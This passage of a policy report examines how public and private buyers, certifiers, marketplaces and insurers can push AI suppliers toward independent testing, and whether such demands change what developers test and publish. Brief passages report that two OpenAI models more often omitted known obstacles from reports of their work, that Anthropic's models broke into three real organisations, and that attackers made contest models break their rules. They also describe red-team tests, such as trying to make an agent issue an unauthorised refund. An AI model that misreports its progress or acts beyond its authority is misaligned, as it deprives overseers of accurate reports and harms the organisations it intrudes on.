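Public bodies in the European Union can use voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists updated in 2025 with the European Commission's support. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other purchases. The full version closely follows the EU's AI Act. The supplier must manage risks, keep technical documentation and test the system before delivery, and the buyer may audit the supplier or send someone else to do it.

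These clauses go further than the American texts in one respect. They require the supplier to test the product for the buyer's intended purpose, though the supplier may still do the testing itself. The audit right lets a buyer bring in an outsider, but the buyer does not have to use it, and a small town may never have the money to do so. The right can still be worth having if the contract sets a large enough penalty for false records.

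Canada instead puts the duty on the agency. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. For any system above the lowest level of impact, a department must have at least one qualified expert review it, and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. The expert may be a university researcher, a specialist from a nonprofit or a contractor, among others. Departments must also keep the right to test proprietary software they buy.

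Of all these arrangements, Canada's comes closest to giving buyers an outside opinion that they can read. The department chooses the expert, so the vendor can't pick a lenient one, and other governments can learn from the published summary. However, a department that has already announced a new system may also prefer a lenient reviewer, and the reviewer can be a government expert. The directive requires only a review, so an expert could comply by reading documents without ever trying to make the system fail.

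The city could adopt the Canadian duty with a small change. It would pick a reviewer who knows benefits law, pay for several days of attempts to make the assistant give wrong or harmful answers, and publish a summary before residents start using the assistant.

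## What companies, cloud sellers and insurers require

Private companies can demand any test that a supplier will agree to. Large companies usually begin with a questionnaire, and some add contract terms or ask for a certificate. Small buyers have less bargaining power, but a cloud marketplace or an insurer that serves thousands of them could demand a test for all of them.

### Supplier questionnaires

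Buyers of cloud services often send suppliers a standard list of security questions. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, updated its list for AI, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). The questions are based on the alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a free catalogue of measures for securing and governing AI. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), the new edition of the catalogue has 247 control objectives in 18 areas and comes with material for auditors.

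The AI list extends the alliance's older list for ordinary cloud services. In the older list, the alliance asks whether the supplier has arranged periodic penetration tests by independent third parties. The supplier answers yes, no or not applicable, and doesn't have to explain the answer. A supplier can truthfully answer yes without attaching the report, even if its last test went badly.

The alliance offers the AI questions to suppliers assessing themselves and to buyers evaluating a supplier. In either case, a yes answer is only the supplier's own claim until the buyer asks for evidence.

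An auditor can check the answers but may rely on other people's checks. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* suggests that auditors examine SOC 2, ISO 42001 or similar reports where applicable. A buyer could therefore receive answers based on a certificate that is itself based on tests by the supplier's own staff.

Shared Assessments, a membership organisation, sells another common questionnaire, the SIG. According to Glacis, which sells AI compliance tools, the 2024 edition has more than 600 questions, including a new section on AI risk. At five minutes a question, the city's forty-person integrator would need about 50 hours to answer them all, and it might learn more about its assistant by spending that time on testing.

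Banks may soon get more specific guidance. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, published draft practices for using AI, but they are not in force. The draft covers red-teaming, rights to audit suppliers, and pooled audits that several institutions share, according to *Response to Consultation* by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents.

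AIUC recommends that a bank's assessment record include the exact configuration, the date and scope of testing, any unresolved problems, and the changes that would require a new assessment. The city could ask the integrator for the same details instead of a yes-or-no answer.

### What JPMorganChase asks of its suppliers

JPMorganChase has far more bargaining power than a city, so its demands help show what a supplier might accept. In *An open letter to third-party suppliers*, Patrick Opet (2025), the bank's chief information security officer, asked software companies for "continuous, demonstrable evidence" that their security works, in addition to annual compliance checks. He wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to cut off some of them while it dealt with the threat.

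Opet was mainly worried about online software that connects directly to a customer's internal systems. His example was an AI calendar service with access to company email, which an attacker could exploit to read confidential messages. He urged other customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something safer, but he did not ask for red-teaming of AI models.

Opet's letter does not require documents on training data, fairness assessments or monitoring, although Buckley (2025), in *Infrastructure for Trust*, told members of the British trade association techUK that the bank now required them.

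The bank's contract terms are more concrete. A December 2025 update to JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) requires suppliers to run penetration tests at defined intervals and regular exercises such as red-teaming. Suppliers must also look for weaknesses through scans, internal assessments and "external vulnerability identifications programs", which could include a bug bounty. None of the changes requires an outside tester or deals with how AI models behave.

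Suppliers must rank each weakness by CVSS, a standard severity scale for security flaws. CVSS works for a fault in a login page, but it offers no sensible way to score an assistant's error in telling an eligible family not to apply for a benefit, because that error involves no security breach.

In February 2026 the bank also wrote to suppliers of AI systems, asking them to support watermarking or disclosure of AI-generated content, record keeping, human oversight and CE marking (Fox, 2026, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*). It did not mention testing, although a supplier may have to test a high-risk product before applying the CE mark.

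JPMorganChase's public documents don't support the idea that large buyers already require outside red-teaming of AI, though the bank may well ask for more in individual contracts or test AI products itself.

### Two certificates for AI

A buyer that wants more than the supplier's own assurances can ask for a certificate. The two main options, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, cover very different things.

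ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. One of its controls requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to set criteria for doing so. The organisation's own staff may run the tests. An auditor checks whether the organisation follows its procedures, so a company with a modest testing plan could pass if it followed the plan.

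The certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits along the way, according to StartISO's online course *Maintaining Compliance*. TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, which covers management systems in general, explains that a certification firm may suspend a certificate if a company stops meeting the requirements. A developer would probably not lose its certificate because a model failed a safety test, if it handled the failure as its procedures require.

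AIUC-1 covers a particular AI agent, including its tools and settings. The July 2026 text, which AIUC submitted with its consultation response, requires vendors to "appoint expert third parties" at least every three months to test for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the product's purpose and unauthorised use of tools. Vendors must also have an adversarial testing programme that includes attacks such as jailbreaks at least every three months. That requirement's heading mentions third-party testing, but its text doesn't specify who must do the work.

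AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, any limits on transactions, and records of what the agent did. A tester then tries to make the agent act without authority. The resulting report gives the criteria for passing, the tester's findings, and the results of fixes and retests. The buyer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

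| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | One AI agent, with its tools and settings |
| What it requires on testing | Documented checks, which staff may carry out | Outside tests at least every three months |
| Who assesses | A certification firm | An accredited auditor reviews the controls; AIUC runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate |
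| Who pays | The organisation that wants the certificate | The vendor that wants the certificate |
| Some holders | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | UiPath, Intercom, ElevenLabs |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with audits in between | Twelve months, if the quarterly tests continue |
| What follows a failure | Correction, and possibly suspension | Repairs before the vendor gets the certificate |

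The audit firm Sensiba describes the repairs before certification, and Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* gives the twelve-month limit. LRQA, which also offers services related to the certificate, identifies the three AIUC-1 holders. All three firms have something to sell, but the process they describe is consistent with AIUC's own account.

AIUC-1 suits the city better because it covers the finished product and requires outside tests. But its testing requirements set no maximum failure rate, so the city would still need to read the test results. According to ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, 65 of the standard's 130 controls are optional, depending on what the agent does, so two certified products may have passed different sets of checks.

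Three months is also a long gap between outside tests for an assistant that changes often. If the integrator introduces a fault at a random moment, the next test is on average 45 days away. At 2,000 conversations a day, residents would have about 90,000 conversations before then. AIUC-1 reduces this risk by requiring a named person to approve certain changes, such as a new model or the removal of a safeguard. It also suggests approval for any change that moves performance on the vendor's tests by 10%. But a fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% would stay below that threshold while raising wrong answers from 40 a day to 200.

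The standard may also discourage disclosure. One requirement is that vendors control what they publish about their systems, and AIUC's examples of information to limit include performance metrics. Model cards are optional. A buyer comparing products before a tender needs performance figures, so the city should ask for them under a confidentiality agreement.

The requirement most useful to the city is outside testing of "customer-defined risk", although the vendor draws up the list of risks to be tested. The city most fears wrong advice about eligibility, so it could ask the integrator to add that to the list for the quarterly tests.

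### Who profits from the certificates

AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard, runs the recurring tests and issues the certificates. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC staff also help vendors find and close gaps in their preparations. This means AIUC is partly checking work it helped with, although a separate auditor reviews the vendor's controls.

AIUC also earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, plus a further "contingent" commission, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. (Mindgard sells AI security testing and may compete for the same customers.) Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are, so AIUC would lose some income if certified agents caused many claims.

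This gives a certifier a reason to be strict, but it may be a weak one. Suppose a certifier would earn $40,000 in fees and commission by approving a doubtful agent, and would lose $100,000 in later commission if the agent caused a large claim. Approving the agent would be profitable on average if the chance of such a claim was below 40%.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few assessors or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 because AIUC runs the recurring tests for every certificate, so if its tests miss a type of attack, they will miss it in every certified product.

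Audit firms also have a financial interest in these requirements. Schellman was the first US-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 and later became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. It presents the two standards as complementary, and they do cover different things, but Schellman earns more if buyers ask for both.

### Marketplaces that rank models

Many integrators choose a model from a cloud company's catalogue, where they can compare models from several developers. Since 2025 Microsoft has ranked models in its catalogue on safety as well as quality, cost and speed. It bases the safety ranking on standard tests, including one of how often known attacks get a harmful answer. The ranking is information for customers, and a model with a poor score can stay on sale.

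A ranking could still influence developers without any customer having to negotiate. In the earlier repair example, the developer repairs the flaw if buyers who provide at least 15% of its margin would leave over a bad result. If the developer earns 40% of its margin through one marketplace, three in eight of its customers there would have to choose by the safety score to prompt the repair.

However, the 15% figure assumes that the test has a 40% chance of exposing the flaw. If a fixed set of public questions has only a 10% chance, buyers who provide 60% of the margin would have to care, and the whole marketplace brings in less than that. The ranking also leaves out the integrator's additions, as do other tests of the bare model.

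Microsoft's interests are mixed. Customers who trust its catalogue will probably buy more through it, but Microsoft also earns money from models that score badly, and it owns a large stake in OpenAI, whose models it ranks. A marketplace could put more pressure on developers by listing only models with a recent outside test, but it would lose sales whenever a popular developer refused to have its models tested.

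### Insurers that exclude AI or price it

Insurers can press for tests by excluding AI losses from ordinary policies, so that a vendor has to buy separate cover on terms that include a test. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI losses from general liability policies using standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. Each insurer decides whether to use the wording, so two vendors with otherwise similar policies may have different cover.

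An insurer can also charge less for a product that has passed a test. Suppose a vendor with a sound assistant costs an insurer an average of $10,000 a year in claims, and a vendor with an unsound one costs $50,000. Half of the vendors have sound assistants, but the insurer can't tell which ones.

| What the insurer knows | Chance that the assistant is sound | Expected claims per year |
|---|---|---|
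| Nothing | 50% | $30,000 |
| It passed the shallow test | 61% | $25,500 |
| It passed the deep test | 90% | $13,800 |

The insurer could offer a discount of up to about $16,000 a year for passing the deep test, but only $4,500 for the shallow one. Unlike a hurried purchasing officer, the insurer loses money if it confuses the two tests. But insurers need data on past claims to estimate these discounts, and AI agents are too new to have produced many claims.

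At least one insurer already seems to link cover to testing. In a promotional account, LRQA, which has a stake in the certificate, reports that AIUC-1 certification "unlocked" insurance for ElevenLabs' voice agents. The account does not show how much the test results affected the price.

Governments could increase demand for such policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments rule quickly on insurers' pending requests to exclude AI risks, and that they require frontier AI companies selling to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. Both measures are still proposals. Two of the coauthors work for AIUC, which would probably gain from the insurance requirement.

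Insurance would do little about some of the harms that matter most to the city. An insurer pays only when somebody makes a claim, so it has no financial reason to look for wrong advice that residents never notice.

### What reaches a city of 300,000 people

The Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue is free, so the city could start using the questionnaire immediately. It should pick the roughly twenty questions that matter for a benefits assistant and ask for a document to support each answer.

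The city may benefit indirectly from what larger buyers demand. JPMorganChase extends its minimum requirements to its suppliers' subcontractors, so a developer whose model reaches the bank through another company may have to meet them. Any repair to a model that the bank and the city both use would help the city too. But the bank won't ask anyone to test advice about housing benefit, and it probably has no dealings with the city's integrator.

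The developer may well already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which gives the city some assurance that somebody is responsible for testing. The integrator is less likely to hold either that certificate or an AIUC-1 certificate. If the city required AIUC-1 in its tender, small vendors might stay away or add the cost to their price, so the city would do better to give extra points for a current AIUC-1 certificate and accept equivalent test reports. Marketplace scores can help the integrator choose a model, and the city can ask which scores the integrator looked at.

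The contract should also require the integrator to show that its insurance covers wrong advice from an AI system, because a general liability policy may now exclude it. Many US local governments buy their own insurance through pools they run together. If a pool's members used the same assistant, the pool could commission one outside test for all of them. Because the members own the pool, they could tell it to also test for errors that never lead to a claim.

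## Whether buyers' demands change what developers test and publish

The last two claims in the case for buyer requirements are that buyers act on what they learn and that developers respond. The most detailed evidence on both comes from the GovAI Coalition, the group of US state and local governments that wrote the AI FactSheet. The coalition has more than 600 public-sector members. Vendors generally have to complete the FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to member agencies, but they decide how much to reveal.

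### What vendors wrote on the FactSheet

Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They also scored the 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, had devised to judge how much vendors of public-sector AI disclose.

Vendors were most open about what their products were for, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" that could describe almost any product. Another ten named the type of data but rarely explained how they had obtained it or which populations it covered.

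Of the 21 vendors that gave no performance results, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. No vendor reported a result on a public dataset, so agencies could not easily compare two products. Asked about performance, one vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, which is useful to an agency but doesn't show whether the reports are accurate.

Vendors had good reason to treat the form partly as marketing. The coalition keeps a searchable registry of FactSheets, so the form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Vendors also feared that rivals would use public-records requests to get whatever they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". A frank answer could therefore put a vendor at a disadvantage, and vendors risked little by being vague because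 the coalition mainly checked that the form was complete.

By Grossman's argument about disclosure, vendors with good results should publish them, which would make vendors that don't publish look bad. Yet most of these vendors did not publish results. Perhaps few had good results, or perhaps they expected that agencies would not check the numbers or mark down vendors that left them out.

### Whether agencies acted on the answers

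Agencies wanted different things from the form. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it worked, while an AI programme manager in a much larger city was always thinking about training data. A vendor that sells to both can satisfy the finance specialist with a sales pitch about how the product solves the problem.

Some agencies got more information from vendors by talking to them. A privacy specialist recalled that one vendor answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. Another vendor said that, in its experience, sharing more with state and local governments led to better opportunities. This is direct testimony that buyers reward openness, but it is one vendor's impression.

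Kuehnert and colleagues did not track whether a good answer won a contract or an evasive one lost it. They also recruited people already active in the coalition, who probably care about disclosure more than most. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a required form can produce little information than that buyers ignore the information they have.

They recommend that the coalition not certify a product's quality based on its FactSheet alone, and suggest that it help governments share their experiences as customers. They say agencies should use the FactSheet to start a conversation, then add independent audits, trial runs or their own tests. The city could easily start that conversation. If a bidder claims 90% accuracy, the city can ask who wrote the test questions, how many there were, and what the wrong answers looked like.

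### Outside tests at five developers

Many vendors build on another company's model ("everyone is using GPT", as one participant in the study put it), so what a few large developers publish limits what hundreds of smaller companies can tell their customers.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Five concern risk, including whether the developer names the outsiders who tested a model before release and those it hired to evaluate risks. The table's last column gives each developer's score on those five. The other columns draw mainly on Brundage and colleagues, who described outside testing as it stood in January 2026.

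| Developer | Who tested from outside | What testers could examine | Testers' own reports | Risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and the UK and US government institutes, among others | Mostly inputs and outputs; METR also heard privately what OpenAI expected of future models | Some are public, including METR's on GPT-5.1 Codex-Max | 3 of 5 |
| Anthropic | METR and the UK and US government institutes, among others | Mostly inputs and outputs; METR also reviewed test results and descriptions of safeguards | Some are public, including METR's on sabotage risk | 3 of 5 |
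| Google | Outsiders whom it often does not name | Usually unclear | Unclear whether testers may publish | 1 of 5 |
| Meta | No hired risk testers named for Llama 4 | Unclear | Unclear | 1 of 5 |
| xAI | No hired risk testers named for Grok 3 | Unclear | Unclear | 0 of 5 |

Testers seldom had more than the usual few weeks, even at the two most open companies. Developers that let testers see a model's written reasoning tended to share fixed examples rather than the reasoning behind every answer. The scores apply to models from the first half of 2025. All five companies have since released newer models, and their practices may have changed.

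In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI called it the first exercise of its kind. A rival has the skill to find faults and usually a motive, but two companies that test each other at the same time both have a reason to soften their criticism. The results did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which had launched before they were published.

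Developers sometimes publish unfavorable findings about their own models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for two later models, where the company admits that they had become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which thezvi thinks fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI also reports in the card that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A customer who relies on an AI agent's progress reports would want to know that, but the card does not indicate whether any customer had asked.

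Buyers learn more when the tester, as well as the developer, can publish results. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with special software unavailable to rival developers. It scored 62.7% on the neutral version of the test. The foundation that runs the test measures ability rather than safety, but a buyer could use the same kind of independent check on a developer's jailbreak results.

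### Three years of transparency scores

The Index has appeared three times, and its average score rose sharply before falling most of the way back.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that wrote their own reports | None | 14 | 7 |
| Average score out of 100 | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Developers changed less than the average scores did. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and many of the others became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing a model's abilities in general terms, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The 2025 edition also added companies that disclose very little, such as xAI, which scored 14.

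But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six. The stricter questions may explain part of each fall, but all five companies faced the same questions, so the large differences between them must have another cause.

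Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions. A smaller effect appeared in 2025, when companies clarified or added to their disclosures after seeing their draft scores, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some of this was correction rather than new disclosure, but companies still answered researchers who had no contracts to award.

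Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding about 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration certain security practices. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 Index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed enough about this to earn the point, some of them because the researchers had asked. The two groups of companies differ, but specific public questions seem to have led to more disclosure than a general promise did.

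Participation fell in 2025 even though the researchers approached more companies. Seven of 23 agreed to write reports, and Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that refused. One company was too busy, and another considered such transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. More companies would probably have taken part if refusing had lost them many sales. But large customers may get answers privately, which would not help the city.

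### Whether business customers make developers more open

The Index also contains some evidence that buyers' demands affect what developers publish. Four of the developers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) sell mainly to other businesses. On questions about data, computing power and other inputs, these four earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. On the five risk questions, the four averaged 60% and the other nine averaged 20%.

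These are only four companies, and Amazon's total of 39 is slightly below the average for all developers. All four also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a company's score. The three other companies that wrote reports (Google, Meta and OpenAI) average 33% on the risk questions. The gap is smaller when the four are compared with these three, but it remains.

The more open companies may have less to lose by disclosing information. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, far below what the leading developers spend. Wan and colleagues found that the developers whose models probably used the most computing power were also the most secretive about it. Copyright lawsuits also give several of them a reason not to disclose their training data. Business customers may therefore get openness mainly from sellers that risk little by disclosing.

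Ordinary computer security gives a clearer hint that customers influence testing. SOC 2 reports and penetration tests, which large customers have long demanded, are now widespread. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading AI developers hire conventional security auditors, while outside checks of risks specific to AI are far less developed. This difference would make sense if developers bought the tests that customers insisted on, but it could also exist because security auditors have had decades to work out their methods.

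Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Index. Wan and colleagues take this to suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one, an explanation that does not involve customers. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Scores ranging from 14 to 95 are hard to explain by pressures that all developers share. But IBM and Midjourney have very different customers, so a company's choice may itself be a response to its customers.

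### Laws, pledges and the order of events

Regulation could also explain what developers disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers have signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies have not.

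California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

In September 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

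| Source of pressure | When it began | What it asks for | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Outside evaluation, if qualified evaluators are available | Developers that sign |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A statement of outside evaluators' involvement | Large frontier developers |
| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Outsiders working inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise |
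| White House accord | September 2026 | An external auditor | Six companies, with no legal penalty |
| GSA's contract clause | October 2026 | Existing documents and automated government tests | Companies that sell through GSA |

The dates rule out some explanations for the scores. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher on the 2025 Index, but most of the reports behind those scores date from May and June 2025, before the code was final. More open companies were probably also more willing to sign. The code could still have had some influence, because drafts had been circulating for months and companies could add disclosures until September. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not yet in force, and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

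Outside testing began before these laws, as OpenAI was already bringing in outside red-teamers for GPT-4 in 2022. The laws may make it harder for developers to stop this testing, which matters because several companies have withdrawn earlier disclosures.

The September 2026 pledges came roughly six weeks after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. The timing suggests that accidents and the prospect of stricter regulation prompted the pledges. But customers had read the same news, and developers might have wanted to reassure them too.

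### Evidence that would separate the causes

Business customers don't seem to have chosen most of the outside tests, judging by their subjects. Brundage and colleagues report that testers with access to non-public information have concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. Governments and safety researchers worry most about these risks. A city or an insurance company would probably ask first about wrong answers and leaked records, although a bank does care about hacking and a defence ministry cares about nearly all of these risks.

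Researchers could also compare one company's products. If buyers' demands lead to more testing, a developer should test the version it sells to businesses more thoroughly than the one it gives away. A law that covers both versions would not produce that difference.

Comparing dates will be harder from now on because New York's law takes effect only 74 days after GSA's clause. If developers publish more in the spring of 2027, both will be plausible causes. Researchers could compare developers that sell through GSA with those that don't, but there are too few developers for a reliable result.

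The most useful evidence is probably in developers' own files. Sales staff often record why they lost a contract, and a company knows when it commissioned each test and who asked for it. A developer could publish how many customers requested outside test results in a year and how many deals it lost for lack of them. Neither the FactSheet study nor the Index includes such records.

Members of the GovAI Coalition could run an experiment in which they give extra points for an independent test in a random half of their tenders, then count how many bids in each half include one. If the points raised the share of bids with a test from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 tenders in each half, counting one bid per tender, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would measure how integrators respond, which is easier to study than how a handful of developers respond.

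There is better evidence that outside tests can change a product. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government institutes found safety problems in models and developers addressed them before release. But the institutes were not customers, so these cases don't show that a buyer's demand would have led to the tests.

### The case for market pressure

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks can give developers strong incentives to reduce risk. Businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they don't know how to measure what could go wrong, so a developer that reduces the uncertainty can sell more. They express this with a formula for what a risky investment is worth to a buyer:

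value = expected gain − λ × standard deviation of the gain.

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the gain is, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose assistant A has an expected gain of $200,000 with a standard deviation of $100,000, and assistant B has an expected gain of $180,000 with a standard deviation of $40,000. A buyer with a λ of 0.5 values A at $150,000 and B at $160,000, so it chooses B, the less uncertain product. A buyer with a λ of 0.2 values A at $180,000 and B at $172,000, so it chooses A, as would any buyer with a λ below one third. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think λ tends to be low when enthusiasm for AI is high, so buyers may give too little weight to the risk just when developers are selling most.

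By this reasoning, a test can be valuable even if it doesn't change the product. If a good report on A reduced the standard deviation to $60,000, A would be worth $20,000 more to the cautious buyer, and a vendor with fifty such customers could afford a serious test.

Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers have tried to keep up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses. This is evidence that nervous buyers can get concessions. But an indemnity does not require suppliers to test anything, and it gives them a reason to test only if they expect to pay out.

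Moreira Tomei and colleagues give an example from commercial property that has the same ambiguity. When insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners installed new roofs, which reduced the damage a storm could do. Others accepted a higher deductible, which only changed who would pay for the damage. The researchers do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

### Where buyers have little leverage

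A buyer's strongest threat is to choose another developer, but the alternatives may be no better. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and in the 2025 contest on AI agents, attackers repeatedly got all 22 models to break their rules. A city that rejected every model with a known weakness would have no assistant. It can still choose a model that resists attacks better than others, since success rates differ widely between models.

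The threat also weakens after the city signs. Suppose running a new tender, loading the benefit rules into another assistant and retraining staff would cost $60,000, and a safer product would save $25,000 a year. The city would gain $15,000 by switching with three years left on the contract, but lose $10,000 with two years left. The integrator can make the same calculation, so it has less reason to repair a flaw late in the contract. A city should therefore ask for test results before it signs, and for the right to end the contract at low cost if the product does badly in a later test.

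Some developers hardly need business customers. Meta earned most of its money from advertising when it released Llama 4, and anyone could download the model. Alibaba and DeepSeek also published their models' weights. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers may have no contract with the developer that it could cancel. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 30 on the Index, even though they are among the most influential developers of open models.

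Even a very large customer may not use its power to ask for more safety, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates. Buyers also tend to overlook harm to other people. The expected gain in the formula is the buyer's own, unless the buyer deliberately counts other people's losses. If assistant A would cause $50,000 more harm to residents than B, the buyer with a λ of 0.2 would still choose A, because that harm does not appear in its accounts. The people at risk from a model that helps someone build a weapon or break into a hospital are usually not the developer's customers.

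Buyers are more demanding when they expect to be harmed themselves. Airline passengers have an interest in safe aircraft, which is one reason airlines and manufacturers came to share it. In 2008, contaminated baby formula put thousands of Chinese infants in hospital, and many parents were still looking for foreign milk more than a decade later. The response was strong, but it came after the harm and also hurt Chinese producers that had done nothing wrong.

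### Pooled purchasing, public procurement and law

Buyers can gain some leverage by acting together. In the earlier repair example, the developer would fix the flaw if 150 cities like the one described had the same requirement. The GovAI Coalition has four times that many members, although many are smaller and would pay the developer less. Members would have to agree on a test, refuse products that failed it and keep refusing even when a vendor offered one of them a discount. That would be much harder than agreeing on a form, as they have done so far.

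Public buyers can also count harm that a private company would ignore. The city could include wrongly refused benefits when it scores bids, at their full cost to residents, and would then prefer assistant B in the example above. The audit requirements that Brundage and colleagues want in public procurement would be strictest for uses such as health and defence. These requirements would not apply to a developer that doesn't sell to governments, either directly or through an integrator.

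A law can apply to that developer and protect people who never signed a contract. It also stops careless competitors from undercutting careful developers. Experience with product safety suggests that voluntary demand can get many products tested before a law requires it. The safety mark of UL, an American testing organisation, goes on 22 billion products a year. Even so, Brundage and colleagues conclude that governments have often had to make testing compulsory to get every manufacturer to take part.

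Buyers can use the documents that laws require. European retailers, for example, ask to see the documents behind a product's CE mark before they stock it. The city could use SB 53 in a similar way. If its integrator builds on a frontier model from a large developer, the city can read the developer's statement about outside evaluators for free. If the statement shows that no outsider tested the model, the city can ask the integrator why it chose that model. The statement will not cover benefits advice, so the city still has to pay to test that itself or share the cost with other cities.
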